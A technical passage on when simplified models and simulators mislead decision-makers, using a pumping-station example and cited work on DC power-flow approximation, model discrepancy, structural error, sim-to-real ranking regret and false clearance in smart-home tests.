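Repeated use or a wider choice of actions brings the ranker closer to the theorem's conditions. If the station diverts water in ten storms and repairs the culvert after every collapse, the chance of at least one collapse is 89%. A program that could also adjust how much water to divert could keep increasing the load as long as the saving grew.

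One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that a suitable proxy rises only when real value does. This is difficult because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. The station could approximate it by barring any action that uses equipment outside the model, which would remove the diversion.

The other remedy is for a person to revise the proxy as conditions change. The proxy should contain the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at the start. At the middle row, all four attributes are equally worth raising, so the person should stop the machine there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach gives steady improvement up to such a point, assuming that the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly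 compared with how often the person steps in.

### Voltage in the DC approximation

Grid engineers know exactly what one of their most common stand-ins leaves out. The full alternating-current (AC) equations relate active power, which does useful work, and reactive power to the voltage at each bus, or junction in the network. Each voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle, which describes the timing of its oscillation. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, lists the assumptions that reduce these equations to the DC approximation:

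1. A line's resistance is much smaller than its reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from the line's magnetic field.
2. The phase angles at neighbouring buses differ only slightly, usually by no more than 30 degrees. The sine of the difference is then close to the difference itself, and its cosine is close to 1.
3. Every voltage magnitude equals 1.0 times its nominal value.
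4. Reactive flows are much smaller than active ones.

The active flow on a line is then a constant times the difference in phase angle between its two ends.

On a scale where normal voltage is 1, the DC model sets the voltage at every bus to exactly 1.0 after every action, so a ranker that uses it can never detect a voltage outside the range 0.95 to 1.05. Suppose a line with a reactance of 0.1 must carry 0.6 units of reactive power. The voltage drops by roughly 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 along the line, so if it is 1.0 at one end, it is about 0.94 at the other, which is below the limit. The DC model gives 1.0 at both ends regardless of the reactive power.

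The OPF in Baker's title is optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest workable generator outputs. Baker proves that no set of generator outputs satisfies both the DC and the AC versions of this problem. The proof assumes that demand at each bus is fixed, that at least one line carries power, that lines have positive resistance and reactance, and that the matrix describing the connections is symmetric. In the DC equations, the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 is exactly minus the flow from 2 to 1. Adding up the equations for all the buses cancels every flow, which leaves

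total generation = total demand

Real lines lose energy as heat, so the AC equations require total generation to exceed total demand. If demand is 100 megawatts and the lines lose 2, the DC plan supplies only 100 of the 102 megawatts needed. In 5,000 simulated cases on a 14-bus grid, Baker found that this gap grew with demand.

In practice, operators account for losses, for example by having one generator supply the lost energy or by adding fictitious demand at each bus. Baker argues that the DC solution still violates the AC equations after such corrections, because it keeps every voltage at 1.0. Many grid operators therefore start with the DC solution and adjust it repeatedly until it satisfies the AC equations.

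Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimate the minimum cost of repairing a DC plan so that it satisfies the AC equations. Their program starts from the DC plan, heavily penalizes changes to any generator's active output, and repeatedly halves the penalty to find which generators move first. It then frees the generators in that order until the AC equations have a solution without cutting off any customers. On a set of standard test grids, the repair involved generators with 15.6% of total capacity on average, and the final plan cost 1.10% more than one based on the AC equations from the start. On a large grid with 6,515 buses, the program had to free 152 generators, and the final plan cost 1.95% more.

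Operators' adjustments may cost more, because the estimate assumes that voltages and reactive power can adjust freely within their limits. The program also uses an approximate order of generators and solutions that may be only locally optimal, so its figures are estimates of the minimum. Even so, the average added cost of about 1% is modest, given that the equations' solutions are never feasible. Speed is also a weaker reason for using these equations than it was. Johnson and Shin cite a solution of the AC problem for 78,484 buses in about 16 seconds on a graphics processor.

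The repair works because the operators have a second model that includes voltage. The pumping station has no second model that includes a culvert, so nothing prompts anyone to correct the diversion's score.

### When the variable is there but the equation is wrong

A stand-in can include the right variable and still have a structural error in its equation, such as treating the pumping station's rate as constant. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019) calls this "model inadequacy" and treats it as a worse problem than inaccurate parameters.

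The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to allow for such errors in 2001. They add a discrepancy term δ, which can vary with the conditions x:

measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

θ stands for the simulator's adjustable parameters. Engineers estimate θ and δ together from the measurements. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review of statistical methods for physical models, explains that without δ, fitting adjusts θ to compensate for structural errors, which makes the parameter values wrong.

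Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed this in 2014 with a simple machine that turns effort into work. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives the equations. With effort x,

real work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

simulated work = θx

The simulator ignores friction, which reduces the machine's output more as effort rises. At very low effort, the machine delivers 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, so the correct value of θ is 0.65. But if engineers measure the machine at efforts spread evenly from 0.2 to 4 and fit the straight line by least squares, they estimate θ at about 0.566.

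More measurements make the engineers more certain of the wrong number. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, 31 measurements give a standard error of about 0.0008, and the correct value is about 110 standard errors from the estimate. With 3,100 measurements, the estimate hardly moves, but the correct value is about 1,100 standard errors away. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) reran the example and found that the simplified model's estimate converges to the wrong value. In a different simple example, *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) also obtained biased and overconfident estimates when it left out the discrepancy.

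The fitted line predicts fairly well where there are measurements, but not beyond them:

| Effort | Real work | Fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −9% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +4% |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.66 | +31% |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.32 | +74% |

A ranker that compared gentle and forceful uses of this machine would underrate the gentlest and greatly overrate the most forceful. This error is visible in the measurements, which lie mostly above the line for efforts up to about 3 and mostly below it for greater efforts. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* recommends adding a discrepancy term when the differences between data and predictions form a smooth pattern like this.

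Adding the discrepancy term δ(x) doesn't by itself recover the correct θ, because for any value of θ, some δ makes the formula fit the data perfectly. If θ is 0.5, for example, δ(x) would equal the real work minus 0.5x. The result therefore depends on what the engineers assume about δ beforehand. If they know that friction is negligible at low effort, they can require δ to start at zero with zero slope, which forces θ to be 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* finds that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method performs well with an informative assumption of this kind, but notes that such detailed knowledge of the discrepancy is hard to obtain.

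A discrepancy term can correct only quantities that the stand-in computes and someone measures. Comparing predicted and actual water levels would reveal the error in the pumping rate but nothing about the culvert.

### Do small structural errors ruin forecasts?

Every stand-in has some structural error, so it matters whether small ones are harmless. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that in nonlinear models they often are not. Their example is a pond in which r is the density of fish as a share of the maximum. A forecaster uses this rule for next week's density:

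4r(1 − r)

The true rule has a slightly different form:

0.9 · 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³)

From the same starting density, the two rules give results that never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting densities close to the real one and ran them forward under both rules. The two sets of forecasts overlapped well after two and four weeks but were almost completely separate after eight. Across 2,048 other starting points, the forecaster's eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases and were seriously misleading in almost half.

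The formula for compounding errors helps explain the timing. On average, the fish rule roughly doubles a small error each week, so L is about 2. An error of 0.005 a week then grows to about 0.075 after four weeks. After eight weeks, the formula gives 1.3, which is more than the whole range of possible densities.

Relying on four-week forecasts can be costly too. Frigg and colleagues imagine a casino that takes bets on the fish density and sets fair odds according to the forecaster's four-week probabilities. Nine gamblers follow simple rules, such as always betting a tenth of their money on outcomes with stated probabilities between 1/16 and 1/8. They know nothing that the casino doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money. In repeated trials from other starting points, each casino began with £1 million. Most went bankrupt after a few rounds,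 and none lasted more than 40.

Frigg and colleagues conclude that structural error is worse than uncertainty about the starting state. A forecaster can handle an uncertain start by giving probabilities, but those probabilities will be wrong if the equations are wrong. Knowing the exact probability distribution of starting states doesn't help, because the model's equations and the true ones still lead to different paths. Philosophers call this sensitivity to structural error the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect.

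Frigg and colleagues use the idea of structural stability to extend the argument beyond fish. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its paths only slightly. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems are structurally unstable and cannot be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues therefore want anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model to give reasons for thinking it is structurally stable. They say they know of no rigorous proof that instability makes probability forecasts diverge as in their example.

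In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), Goodwin and Winsberg dispute how widely this argument applies. They treat it as an argument by analogy and point to differences between the fish model and many models that scientists use for prediction. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that small changes in a model's structure sometimes cause large changes in its forecasts, but question how common this is.

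*Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier, 2021) summarises the critics' two main objections. The first is that there is no general way to measure the distance between two sets of equations, so "a slightly wrong model" has no clear meaning. The second is that a lack of structural stability shows only that a small error can grow large, not that it will. The critics conclude that people should judge each forecast separately.

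Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms. Their restated claim is that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error limits, in principle, how well the model can produce probabilities useful for decisions.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides accept that structural error can be a serious problem in some cases, and that they differ mainly about its scope and the role of structural stability. Lam also explains that Smale's theorem cannot settle the question, because it proves that stability is not a general property of all systems but does not rule out whole classes of stable models.

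Dethier argues that errors matter if they become too large for the decision within the time it covers. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can still predict planetary positions precisely. Newton's equations have a structural error, but their prediction of Mercury's position a century ahead is wrong by only about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width.

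By this standard, the pumping station's tank is much less concerning than the fish pond. A tank carries an existing error forward unchanged, so an error of 0.005 at each step adds up to only 0.04 after eight steps. An error of a few centimetres can still matter for delayed pumping, which leaves a margin of one centimetre.

Dethier suggests checking whether a conclusion is "safe", meaning that it has nearly the same support under other assumptions the evidence doesn't rule out. At the station, delayed pumping is worse than pumping now whenever the scatter in the peak level exceeds about 0.8 cm. The estimated scatter is 5 cm, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The conclusion that partial pumping is better than pumping now is less safe, because the advantage disappears if the scatter is 6.5 cm. The diversion is better than partial pumping only if the culvert's chance of collapse is below about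 8%, and the stand-in's designers assumed that chance was zero by leaving the culvert out.

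## Testing whether a stand-in is good enough to rank actions

The pumping station's stand-in ranks the two worst actions highest. Engineers could discover this before anyone acts on the ranking by comparing the stand-in's predictions with outcomes on the real system. Different comparisons reveal different errors. Predictions that are accurate on average can still put a bad action at the top of the ranking, and even when the top action is a good one, the stand-in can rate other actions as acceptable that fail on the real system.

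### Prediction error, ranking and false clearance

The average prediction error is the mean gap between predicted and realised values, ignoring signs. At the station the gap is 21.0 for delayed pumping, 1.1 for partial pumping, zero for pumping now and 10.0 for the diversion, so the average is 8.0.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of actions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The stand-in's order is D, A, B, C and the true order is B, C, D, A. They agree on two pairs (B above C, and D above A) and disagree on four, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

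Regret depends only on the top choice. The table compares the present stand-in with two invented ones:

| Scores | A | B | C | D | Average error | Kendall's tau | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised values | −11.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.0 | | | |
| Present stand-in | 10 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 8.0 | −0.33 | 5.9 |
| Every score 20 too high | 9.0 | 26.9 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two small errors | −11.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.9 |

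The stand-in with the largest average error ranks the best action first, but the one with the smallest average error does not. Tau can also be misleading, because if the last stand-in had swapped A and D instead of B and C, tau would still be 0.67, but the top choice would be right and the regret would be zero.

A false clearance happens when an action passes a test in simulation and then fails the same test on the real system. The station's stand-in passes all four actions on overflow. If operators used each action equally often, the tank would overflow in about 11% of cases. Even partial pumping, the best choice, can be a false clearance, because it overflows the tank about once in 44 storms. A stand-in that failed every action would never cause a false clearance, but it wouldn't help operators choose between actions.

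### What a high correlation guarantees

Roboticists usually validate a simulator by running several control policies both in simulation and on real robots, then reporting the correlation between the two sets of success rates. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much regret a given correlation allows. None of the 51 correlations published in eleven robotics papers was high enough to guarantee that the simulator's choice of policy for each task would be within five percentage points of the best. The highest, 0.995, still allows a regret of 14.4 points.

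These are worst cases, so the typical loss may be much smaller. They can occur because small errors are enough to cause a wrong choice. Suppose the best policy for a task succeeds 60% of the time and the next best 50%. A simulator that scores both at 55% gives no basis for choosing between them, though each score is off by only 5 points. Errors of that size barely change a correlation computed across easy and hard tasks, because success rates differ much more between those tasks. In one of Viola's examples, two simulators both have a correlation of 0.954 with reality. Using the first to choose policies gives the best one on two tasks out of three and loses 6.7 points on average, while using the second never gives the best one and loses 20 points on average.

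The guarantee weakens as the number of candidate policies grows. With four policies, a correlation of 0.63 or less guarantees nothing, and with fifteen, even a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing.

Simple accuracy is also inflated when failures are rare. Viola cites John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6% correct, although forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. Likewise, a stand-in tested on a year of mostly light rain could predict "no overflow" almost perfectly and still be useless in a heavy storm.

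A more useful statistic is the mean maximum rank violation. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains, a rank correlation treats a swap of two nearly equal policies like a swap of two very different ones. The violation measure uses the real difference between them. For each candidate, it finds the largest real gap to any other candidate that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all the candidates. Viola shows that with K candidates and no tie for first place,

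regret ≤ (K/2) × mean maximum rank violation

When the top choice is wrong, the simulator has swapped it with the truly best candidate. Each of these two candidates then contributes a term at least as large as the regret, so the terms in the average sum to at least twice the regret, and dividing by K gives the bound. In the last row of the table above, the only swap is between B and C, which differ by 1.9. The average is (1.9 + 1.9 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.95, and the bound is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, which equals the regret.

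This bound applies when the ranker chooses an action separately for each storm, but not when it chooses one rule for all storms, because that choice depends on averages across storms. Viola gives an example in which a simulator orders three policies correctly on every task but gives the highest average score to the worst of them.

A simulator with inaccurate scores can still rank policies well if its errors are shared across them. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, using a physics engine as the real system and a learned model as the stand-in. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.962 for the first robot and 0.800 for the second. They then measured the normalised regret of the model's top choice in smaller pools of candidates. As the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies, regret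 for the first robot fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001. For the second, it rose from 0.047 to 0.083, so a tau of 0.800 did not prevent the optimizer's curse.

Trying the leading candidates on the real system reduced regret, and the model was most useful when real trials were scarce. For the second robot, regret was 0.069 when Ariq and Ahmad relied on the model alone and 0.032 when they added 16 real episodes. Adding 64 instead lowered it to 0.018, but ignoring the model and using all 64 for a direct competition between policies gave 0.012.

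*Fidelity Regret* (2026) compares two ways to use a limited budget of accurate tests alongside a less accurate simulator. The first uses about a third of the budget to test the simulator's top designs and rank them again. It did better than trusting the simulator in 330 of 360 cases. The second estimates the rank correlation and uses it to decide whether to trust the simulator. In 63 cases, this method settled on the wrong decision as the sample grew. Measuring the correlation on one quantity and acting on another could also lead to poor choices. Engineers who check that the station's stand-in ranks savings correctly therefore still need to check how it ranks risks.

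In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), ranking a set of trained simulators by their prediction error one step ahead reversed the order given by their error 100 steps ahead. Error eight steps ahead was a better guide. But neither error predicted whether a robot trained in the simulator would walk, and within one group of simulators both gave a partly reversed order.

Researchers can also report ranking accuracy separately from prediction error. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) does this for two robot policies. The policy that did better in simulation also did better in the real trials in eight of nine combinations of scene and task. *YUBI-Real2Sim* does not claim that the simulated success rates match the real ones.

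### Training a simulator to rank correctly

Measuring regret requires the realised values of the candidate actions, which can be hard to obtain. At the station, the penalties for overflow and collapse make outcomes vary widely. To show by a margin of two standard errors that partial pumping is better than the diversion, operators would have to use each in about 52 storms, and the culvert would collapse about ten times in the process.

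Engineers usually fit a learned simulator to existing records and judge it by prediction error. Amad and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *DT²* that prediction error is the wrong target for a simulator used to choose actions. Their paper is about decision-targeted digital twins, where a digital twin is a learned simulator of a particular system, such as a patient.

Their opening example uses two twins of a patient with diabetes to rank three treatment plans, which give high, low or adaptive doses of insulin. A plan's value is the time the patient's glucose spends in the healthy range. The adaptive plan is truly best, but the twin with the lower squared error ranks it last, while the other ranks it first.

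This can happen because squared error doesn't depend on where the edge of the range is. Suppose the healthy range ends at 180 and the adaptive plan really keeps glucose at 175. A prediction of 182 is off by only 7 but earns the plan no credit for time in range, while a prediction of 160 is off by 15 and earns it full credit. The pumping station has the same problem at 100 cm.

#### The theorem

Amad and van der Schaar's first theorem assumes that no simulator in the family being fitted matches the real system exactly on the recorded states and actions. The simulator with the lowest prediction error will then rank some pair of policies wrongly under some reward. The proof builds the example:

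1. Since the simulator isn't exact, there is an action whose chance of leading to some set of outcomes is wrong. Say that the true chance is 0.6 and the simulator gives 0.5.
2. Let that action earn 1 if one of those outcomes occurs and nothing otherwise. It is truly worth 0.6, and the simulator values it at 0.5.
3. Let a second action always earn 0.55. The simulator prefers the second action, but the first is better.

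A deterministic stand-in for a random system always meets the theorem's condition, because it gives a probability of 1 to a single outcome.

The theorem doesn't show that a given simulator misranks the actions anyone cares about, because the proof chooses the reward to fit the error. The same construction works against any inexact simulator, not just the one with the lowest prediction error. A second theorem partly addresses this. If the family contains another simulator whose probability for those outcomes is closer to the truth, say 0.58, then there is a reward for which that simulator ranks the actions correctly and the lowest-error one doesn't. The other simulator could still do worse under a different reward.

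A small experiment shows the problem arising without a specially chosen reward. An action a really changes the state by a − a³, plus noise. The simulator can represent only a straight line, βa, and the records contain actions spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The least-squares slope is

β = 1 − (average of a⁴)/(average of a²) = 1 − 1.0125/0.75 = −0.35

The candidates are −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and a higher state is better. The action 0.58 raises the state by 0.58 − 0.195 = 0.385, but the fitted line predicts a fall of 0.20 and so ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse order. The large actions in the records determine the slope, although none of them is a candidate. When Amad and van der Schaar trained the same line to rank the three candidates, the slope became positive and the order was correct, but the overall fit was worse.

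#### The training method

The true ranking is usually unknown, so their method first estimates it from the records and then trains the simulator to reproduce it:

1. For each candidate policy, fit a function Q(x, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state x and following the policy afterwards. The fit uses the relation Q(x, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(x′, a′), where r is the recorded reward, x′ the recorded next state and a′ the policy's action there. This technique, fitted Q-evaluation, needs no simulator.
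2. For every pair of policies, compute the difference D between their estimated values.
3. Run both policies in the simulator and compute the corresponding difference D̂. To save time, the program simulates only the first steps (20 in most tests) and uses Q for the rest.
4. Adjust the simulator to reduce a mixture of prediction error and ranking loss:

ranking loss = 1 − average over pairs of tanh(D) · tanh(D̂)

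total loss = 0.9 × prediction error + 0.1 × ranking loss

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A pair's loss is 0.07 if D and D̂ are both 2, and 1.93 if D is 2 but D̂ is −2. When D is close to zero, the pair hardly affects training, so the simulator doesn't have to separate policies that are about equally good. Unlike Kendall's tau, which jumps when two policies swap ranks, this loss changes smoothly, so a training program can follow its slope.

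#### Results

The main test used six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot run, with six policies for each. Averaged over five kinds of neural network, the results were:

| | Trained for prediction only | Trained for prediction and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.08 | 1.88 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Squared prediction error | 1.21 | 1.41 |

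Regret fell by 54%, while squared error rose by 17%. The average regret weights some of the six tasks more than others because their rewards differ in size, but the new method also did better in 83% of the individual comparisons.

In a simulated cancer case with five treatment plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while squared error rose by only 2%. When the simulator ranked 11 plans that were not in its training data, regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, but this result is less certain because each figure has a standard error of about 18.

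The target ranking is itself an estimate from old data. If the records rarely include the actions a policy would take, Q can be badly wrong, and the simulator will learn the mistake. Amad and van der Schaar acknowledge this but reply that errors common to all the policies cancel when the program takes differences. This doesn't help with errors that differ between policies.

Their experiments also test only policies that are well represented in the training records, which is the easier case. In the six control tasks, they collected these records by running every candidate policy on the system. The station has no such records for its culvert. If operators have used the culvert twice and it held both times, Q would assign the diversion a high value, and training would push the stand-in to keep ranking it first.

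Q can also rank the policies without the simulator. Fitted Q-evaluation alone had lower regret than the best version of the new simulator on three of the six tasks and higher regret on the other three. Amad and van der Schaar argue for keeping the simulator because people can inspect the course of events it predicts and discard any that is impossible, whereas Q returns only a number.

### Errors in rare actions

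An average error over past records gives little weight to actions that people rarely take. Suppose the station's diversion makes up 1% of the records, and the stand-in's error is 10 for the diversion and 0.1 for everything else. The average error is about 0.2, which looks excellent, but the error in the diversion's score is larger than the gap between any two other actions' scores.

*Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for this problem and tests it on supply chains. The simulator predicts whether an order will be late and how long delivery will take. A second program, the calibrator, gives more weight to actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts badly. The simulator then trains to reduce the weighted error, the calibrator updates its weights, and the two steps repeat. The method separately trains the decision policy on small random variations of each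 state, so that it learns which actions remain better than the others when the prediction shifts.

The comparison is with an earlier method, Sim2Dec, and uses three public sets of order records. The decision score adds normalised profit to the on-time delivery rate, so its maximum is 2.

| Data set | Simulator accuracy, Sim2Dec | Simulator accuracy, Sim2Act | Decision score, Sim2Dec | Decision score, Sim2Act |
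|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataCo | 0.9351 | 0.9352 | 1.103 | 1.123 |
| GlobalStore | 0.9585 | 0.9650 | 1.272 | 1.291 |
| OAS | 0.6258 | 0.6279 | 0.649 | 0.672 |

On DataCo, decisions improved by 1.8% although average accuracy barely changed. Some of that gain may come from the new way of training the policy rather than from the simulator. Cao and colleagues also tested the calibrator alone on DataCo, which gives some separate evidence. When they disturbed the inputs, profit fell by 4.8% with the calibrator and 6.9% without it.

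The largest difference was in the worst outcomes. With disturbed inputs, the average score in the worst 5% of cases on DataCo fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for Sim2Dec, compared with 0.61 for Sim2Act.

The evidence for the claim about rare actions is weaker. Cao and colleagues quote improvements for individual actions only for the most common ones. In GlobalStore, for example, accuracy on an action with 9,132 records rose from 0.945 to 0.953. They also define robustness by the simulator's predicted rewards, which would omit any risk that the simulator omits. The argument that average error hides mistakes about rare actions is sound, but these figures don't establish how well the method corrects them.

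### False clearance in a smart home

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured false clearance directly by running the same commands in a simulated home and a real one. For any test that an action can pass or fail, they define two quantities:

verdict fidelity = P(the simulated and real results agree)

false clearance risk = P(fails in reality, given that it passes in simulation)

A simulator can have high fidelity and still have a high false clearance risk. Suppose that 90 of 100 actions fail both in simulation and in reality, and the other 10 pass in simulation, but five of those fail in reality. Fidelity is 95% because simulation and reality agree on 95 of the 100 actions, but the false clearance risk is 50% because five of the 10 actions that passed in simulation really fail. Both figures exclude trials without usable evidence. Zhan and colleagues report the number of these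 trials separately so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for agreement.

#### The light trials

The real home used ordinary smart lights controlled by Home Assistant, a home-automation program. A camera recorded whether each light was on. A session counted only if the camera showed a clear difference in brightness between "on" and "off". This check ruled out two early sessions, one at dusk and one at midday.

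The simulator, SimuHome, passed all 240 trials with single lights. The results in the real home depended on what the test asked:

| Test | Real failures in 240 trials | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| The command has taken effect when the software reports it complete | 240 | 100% |
| The software reports the new state at the time of the check | 20 | 8.3% |
| The camera sees the new state at the time of the check | 42 | 17.5% |
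| The light has settled in the new state | 0 | 0% |

All 42 failures on camera occurred in checks made up to a quarter of a second after a command to turn a light off, when the light was still on. Every trial passed once the light had time to settle, so testing only the final state would have revealed no failures.

A quarter of a second rarely matters for a lamp. Zhan and colleagues chose lights because failure is harmless, but they have in mind agents that switch off devices such as heaters and then check the result. Some delays are also much longer. In the two cases with the clearest timing, the software still showed the old state at least 160 seconds after someone turned on a television by other means. At the pumping station, a stand-in in which the pumps stop instantly would be wrong in a similar way if the real pumps took several minutes to run down.

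If the 240 trials were independent, seeing no failures would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with the final state being wrong up to about 1.2% of the time. Repeated trials with the same few lights provide less information than independent ones would.

#### Why a second simulator did not help

Comparing a simulator with another one may not reveal its mistakes. Zhan and colleagues tried this with S5-HES, a smart-home simulator from a different team, on 160 of the recorded trials. The two simulators never disagreed on a trial that both could assess.

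Both simulators define success by the light's state, and neither reproduced the delay before the real light changed. They therefore marked every trial they could assess as a success, including those that failed in the home. A second simulator helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's, so agreement between these two is no more informative than agreement between repeated runs of a deterministic stand-in.

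S5-HES detected none of the failures that SimuHome had missed. Requiring a trial to pass in both simulators still lowered the rate of visible failures among passes, from 18.75% (30 of 160) with SimuHome alone to 17.5% (21 of 120), because 40 trials left the count. Those trials had a check after 0.05 seconds, which S5-HES could not assess because it advances in steps of a tenth of a second.

#### Predicting which passes will fail

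False clearances followed a pattern, so Zhan and colleagues tried to predict them. They collected 1,070 pairs of simulated passes and real results over nine sessions. They sorted these by the kind of test, the direction of the command and the route it took through the home's devices. For a group with n passes and k real failures, the predicted risk is

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

A group in which 5 of 9 passes failed gets a forecast of 0.55, and one in which none of 9 failed gets 0.05. The added half keeps the forecast from being 0 or 1. This risk profile was fixed before it was tested on a route in which opening a door switches on a lamp, and the physical version of that route had never been measured. The passes came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, so the test checked whether they held with real devices.

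The forecasts' score was the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better, and predicting a 50% risk every time would score 0.25.

| Forecast | First test: 36 trials in 3 sessions | Second test: 96 trials in 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust each pass (risk of 1%) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rates, ignoring the kind of test | 0.162 | 0.200 |
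| Lookup table of each device's past delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

In all eleven sessions, the profile did better than the forecast that ignored the kind of test. The forecast that trusted the simulated pass did worst both times.

The simple lookup table beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions of the second test, where the researchers controlled the daylight with curtains. Six of those sessions produced identical results trial for trial. A table of past delays works very well when conditions repeat, but Zhan and colleagues suggest that the profile would do better when conditions change. The first test, in natural light, gave some support for this, but its three sessions were too few to show which method was better. A team whose plant runs under steady conditions might reasonably start with the table.

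The predictions come from one home and one untested route, with 132 trials in all. Zhan and colleagues also ran the light trials in an office and a second home, where the final state and the software's reports were always correct. The equipment there reports a change only after the device confirms it. The cameras at those sites couldn't time events within a second, so they provided no evidence about the failures seen in the first home, and nobody tested the risk profile there. The 17.5% figure describes only the particular lights and checks tested, so another plant would need its own measurements.

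### Why tests on past actions flatter a stand-in

Most tests compare a stand-in with records of what operators did, but a ranker will choose differently. A simulator fitted to past behaviour has supporting data only for the combinations of state and action that people tried. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap.

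Suppose that in 100 similar storms, the station's operators pumped partly 60 times, pumped at once 39 times and delayed pumping once. The stand-in passes all these actions, and the tank overflows about twice, which suggests a false clearance risk of 2%. The ranker then takes over, with the diversion barred because the engineers have no records of it. It chooses delayed pumping every time, and the tank overflows in 42% of storms. The 2% estimate was accurate for the operators' mix of actions, but the ranker changed that mix.

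Records of past choices can mislead even when they include an action many times. For example, if experienced operators delay pumping only when the sky looks clear, the records would make delaying look safe, because they reflect the operators' judgement about the weather as well as the effect of the pumps.

Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, built a test that samples actions much more widely. It covers six learned simulators of robot arms and uses physics engines as the reference. Besides ordinary successful movements, the actions include:

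- successful movements with a small change to one part of the command
- movements recorded for one task and replayed in the scene of another
- movements by different human operators, and by robot policies early and late in training, including failed attempts
- movements that come close to an object without touching it, to see whether the simulator moves the object anyway

The more unusual a replayed movement was for the scene, the less accurately the simulators reproduced it. All six simulators also scored 11 to 16 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for policies from early in training than for those from late in training.

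One case study shows how this produces false clearances. Researchers disturbed the command in a cube-stacking task by increasing amounts. In the physics engine, every attempt failed once the disturbance exceeded 0.05. One learned simulator kept showing a successful stack up to 0.37, and another up to 1.78, about 36 times the physics engine's limit. Between 0.05 and each simulator's higher limit, a test in that simulator would pass a movement that fails in the physics engine.

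Testing on familiar actions can also hide the difference between a good simulator and a poor one. Co and colleagues used three of the simulators to generate training data for one task, then trained robot policies on each set. The policies succeeded 78% to 86% of the time on standard movements, but 53%, 34% and 21% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The simulators' scores for replayed movements had the same ranking.

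A better sample for the station would start with the actions the ranker prefers. Engineers can run the ranker on past states, list its top choices and check how many appear in the records. They can fill some gaps by trying delayed pumping in light rain, when the tank has room to spare. If two actions both look safe, choosing between them at random removes the effect of the operators' judgement. Trials in light rain provide little evidence about heavy storms, though, and it would be irresponsible to delay pumping in a heavy storm just to collect data. Some conditions will therefore stay untested, and the engineers need to record which ones.

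### Declaring a validated range

The validated range is the set of states and actions for which someone has compared the stand-in with the real system. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels for deciding how far to trust a learned simulator that generates video, with self-driving cars as their main example. A simulator must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What the developers must show |
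|---|---|
| L0 | The simulated world looks realistic and stays coherent over time |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures |
| L2 | Predictions hold within a declared range and time horizon, and the simulator detects and refuses cases outside it |
| L3 | When something fails at or beyond the edge of the range, people can tell whether the simulator or the tested policy was at fault |
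| L4 | Within the range, success in simulation predicts success in reality |

A simulated pass can count as evidence of safety only at L4. Zhan and colleagues present their smart-home measurements as an example of the evidence L4 requires.

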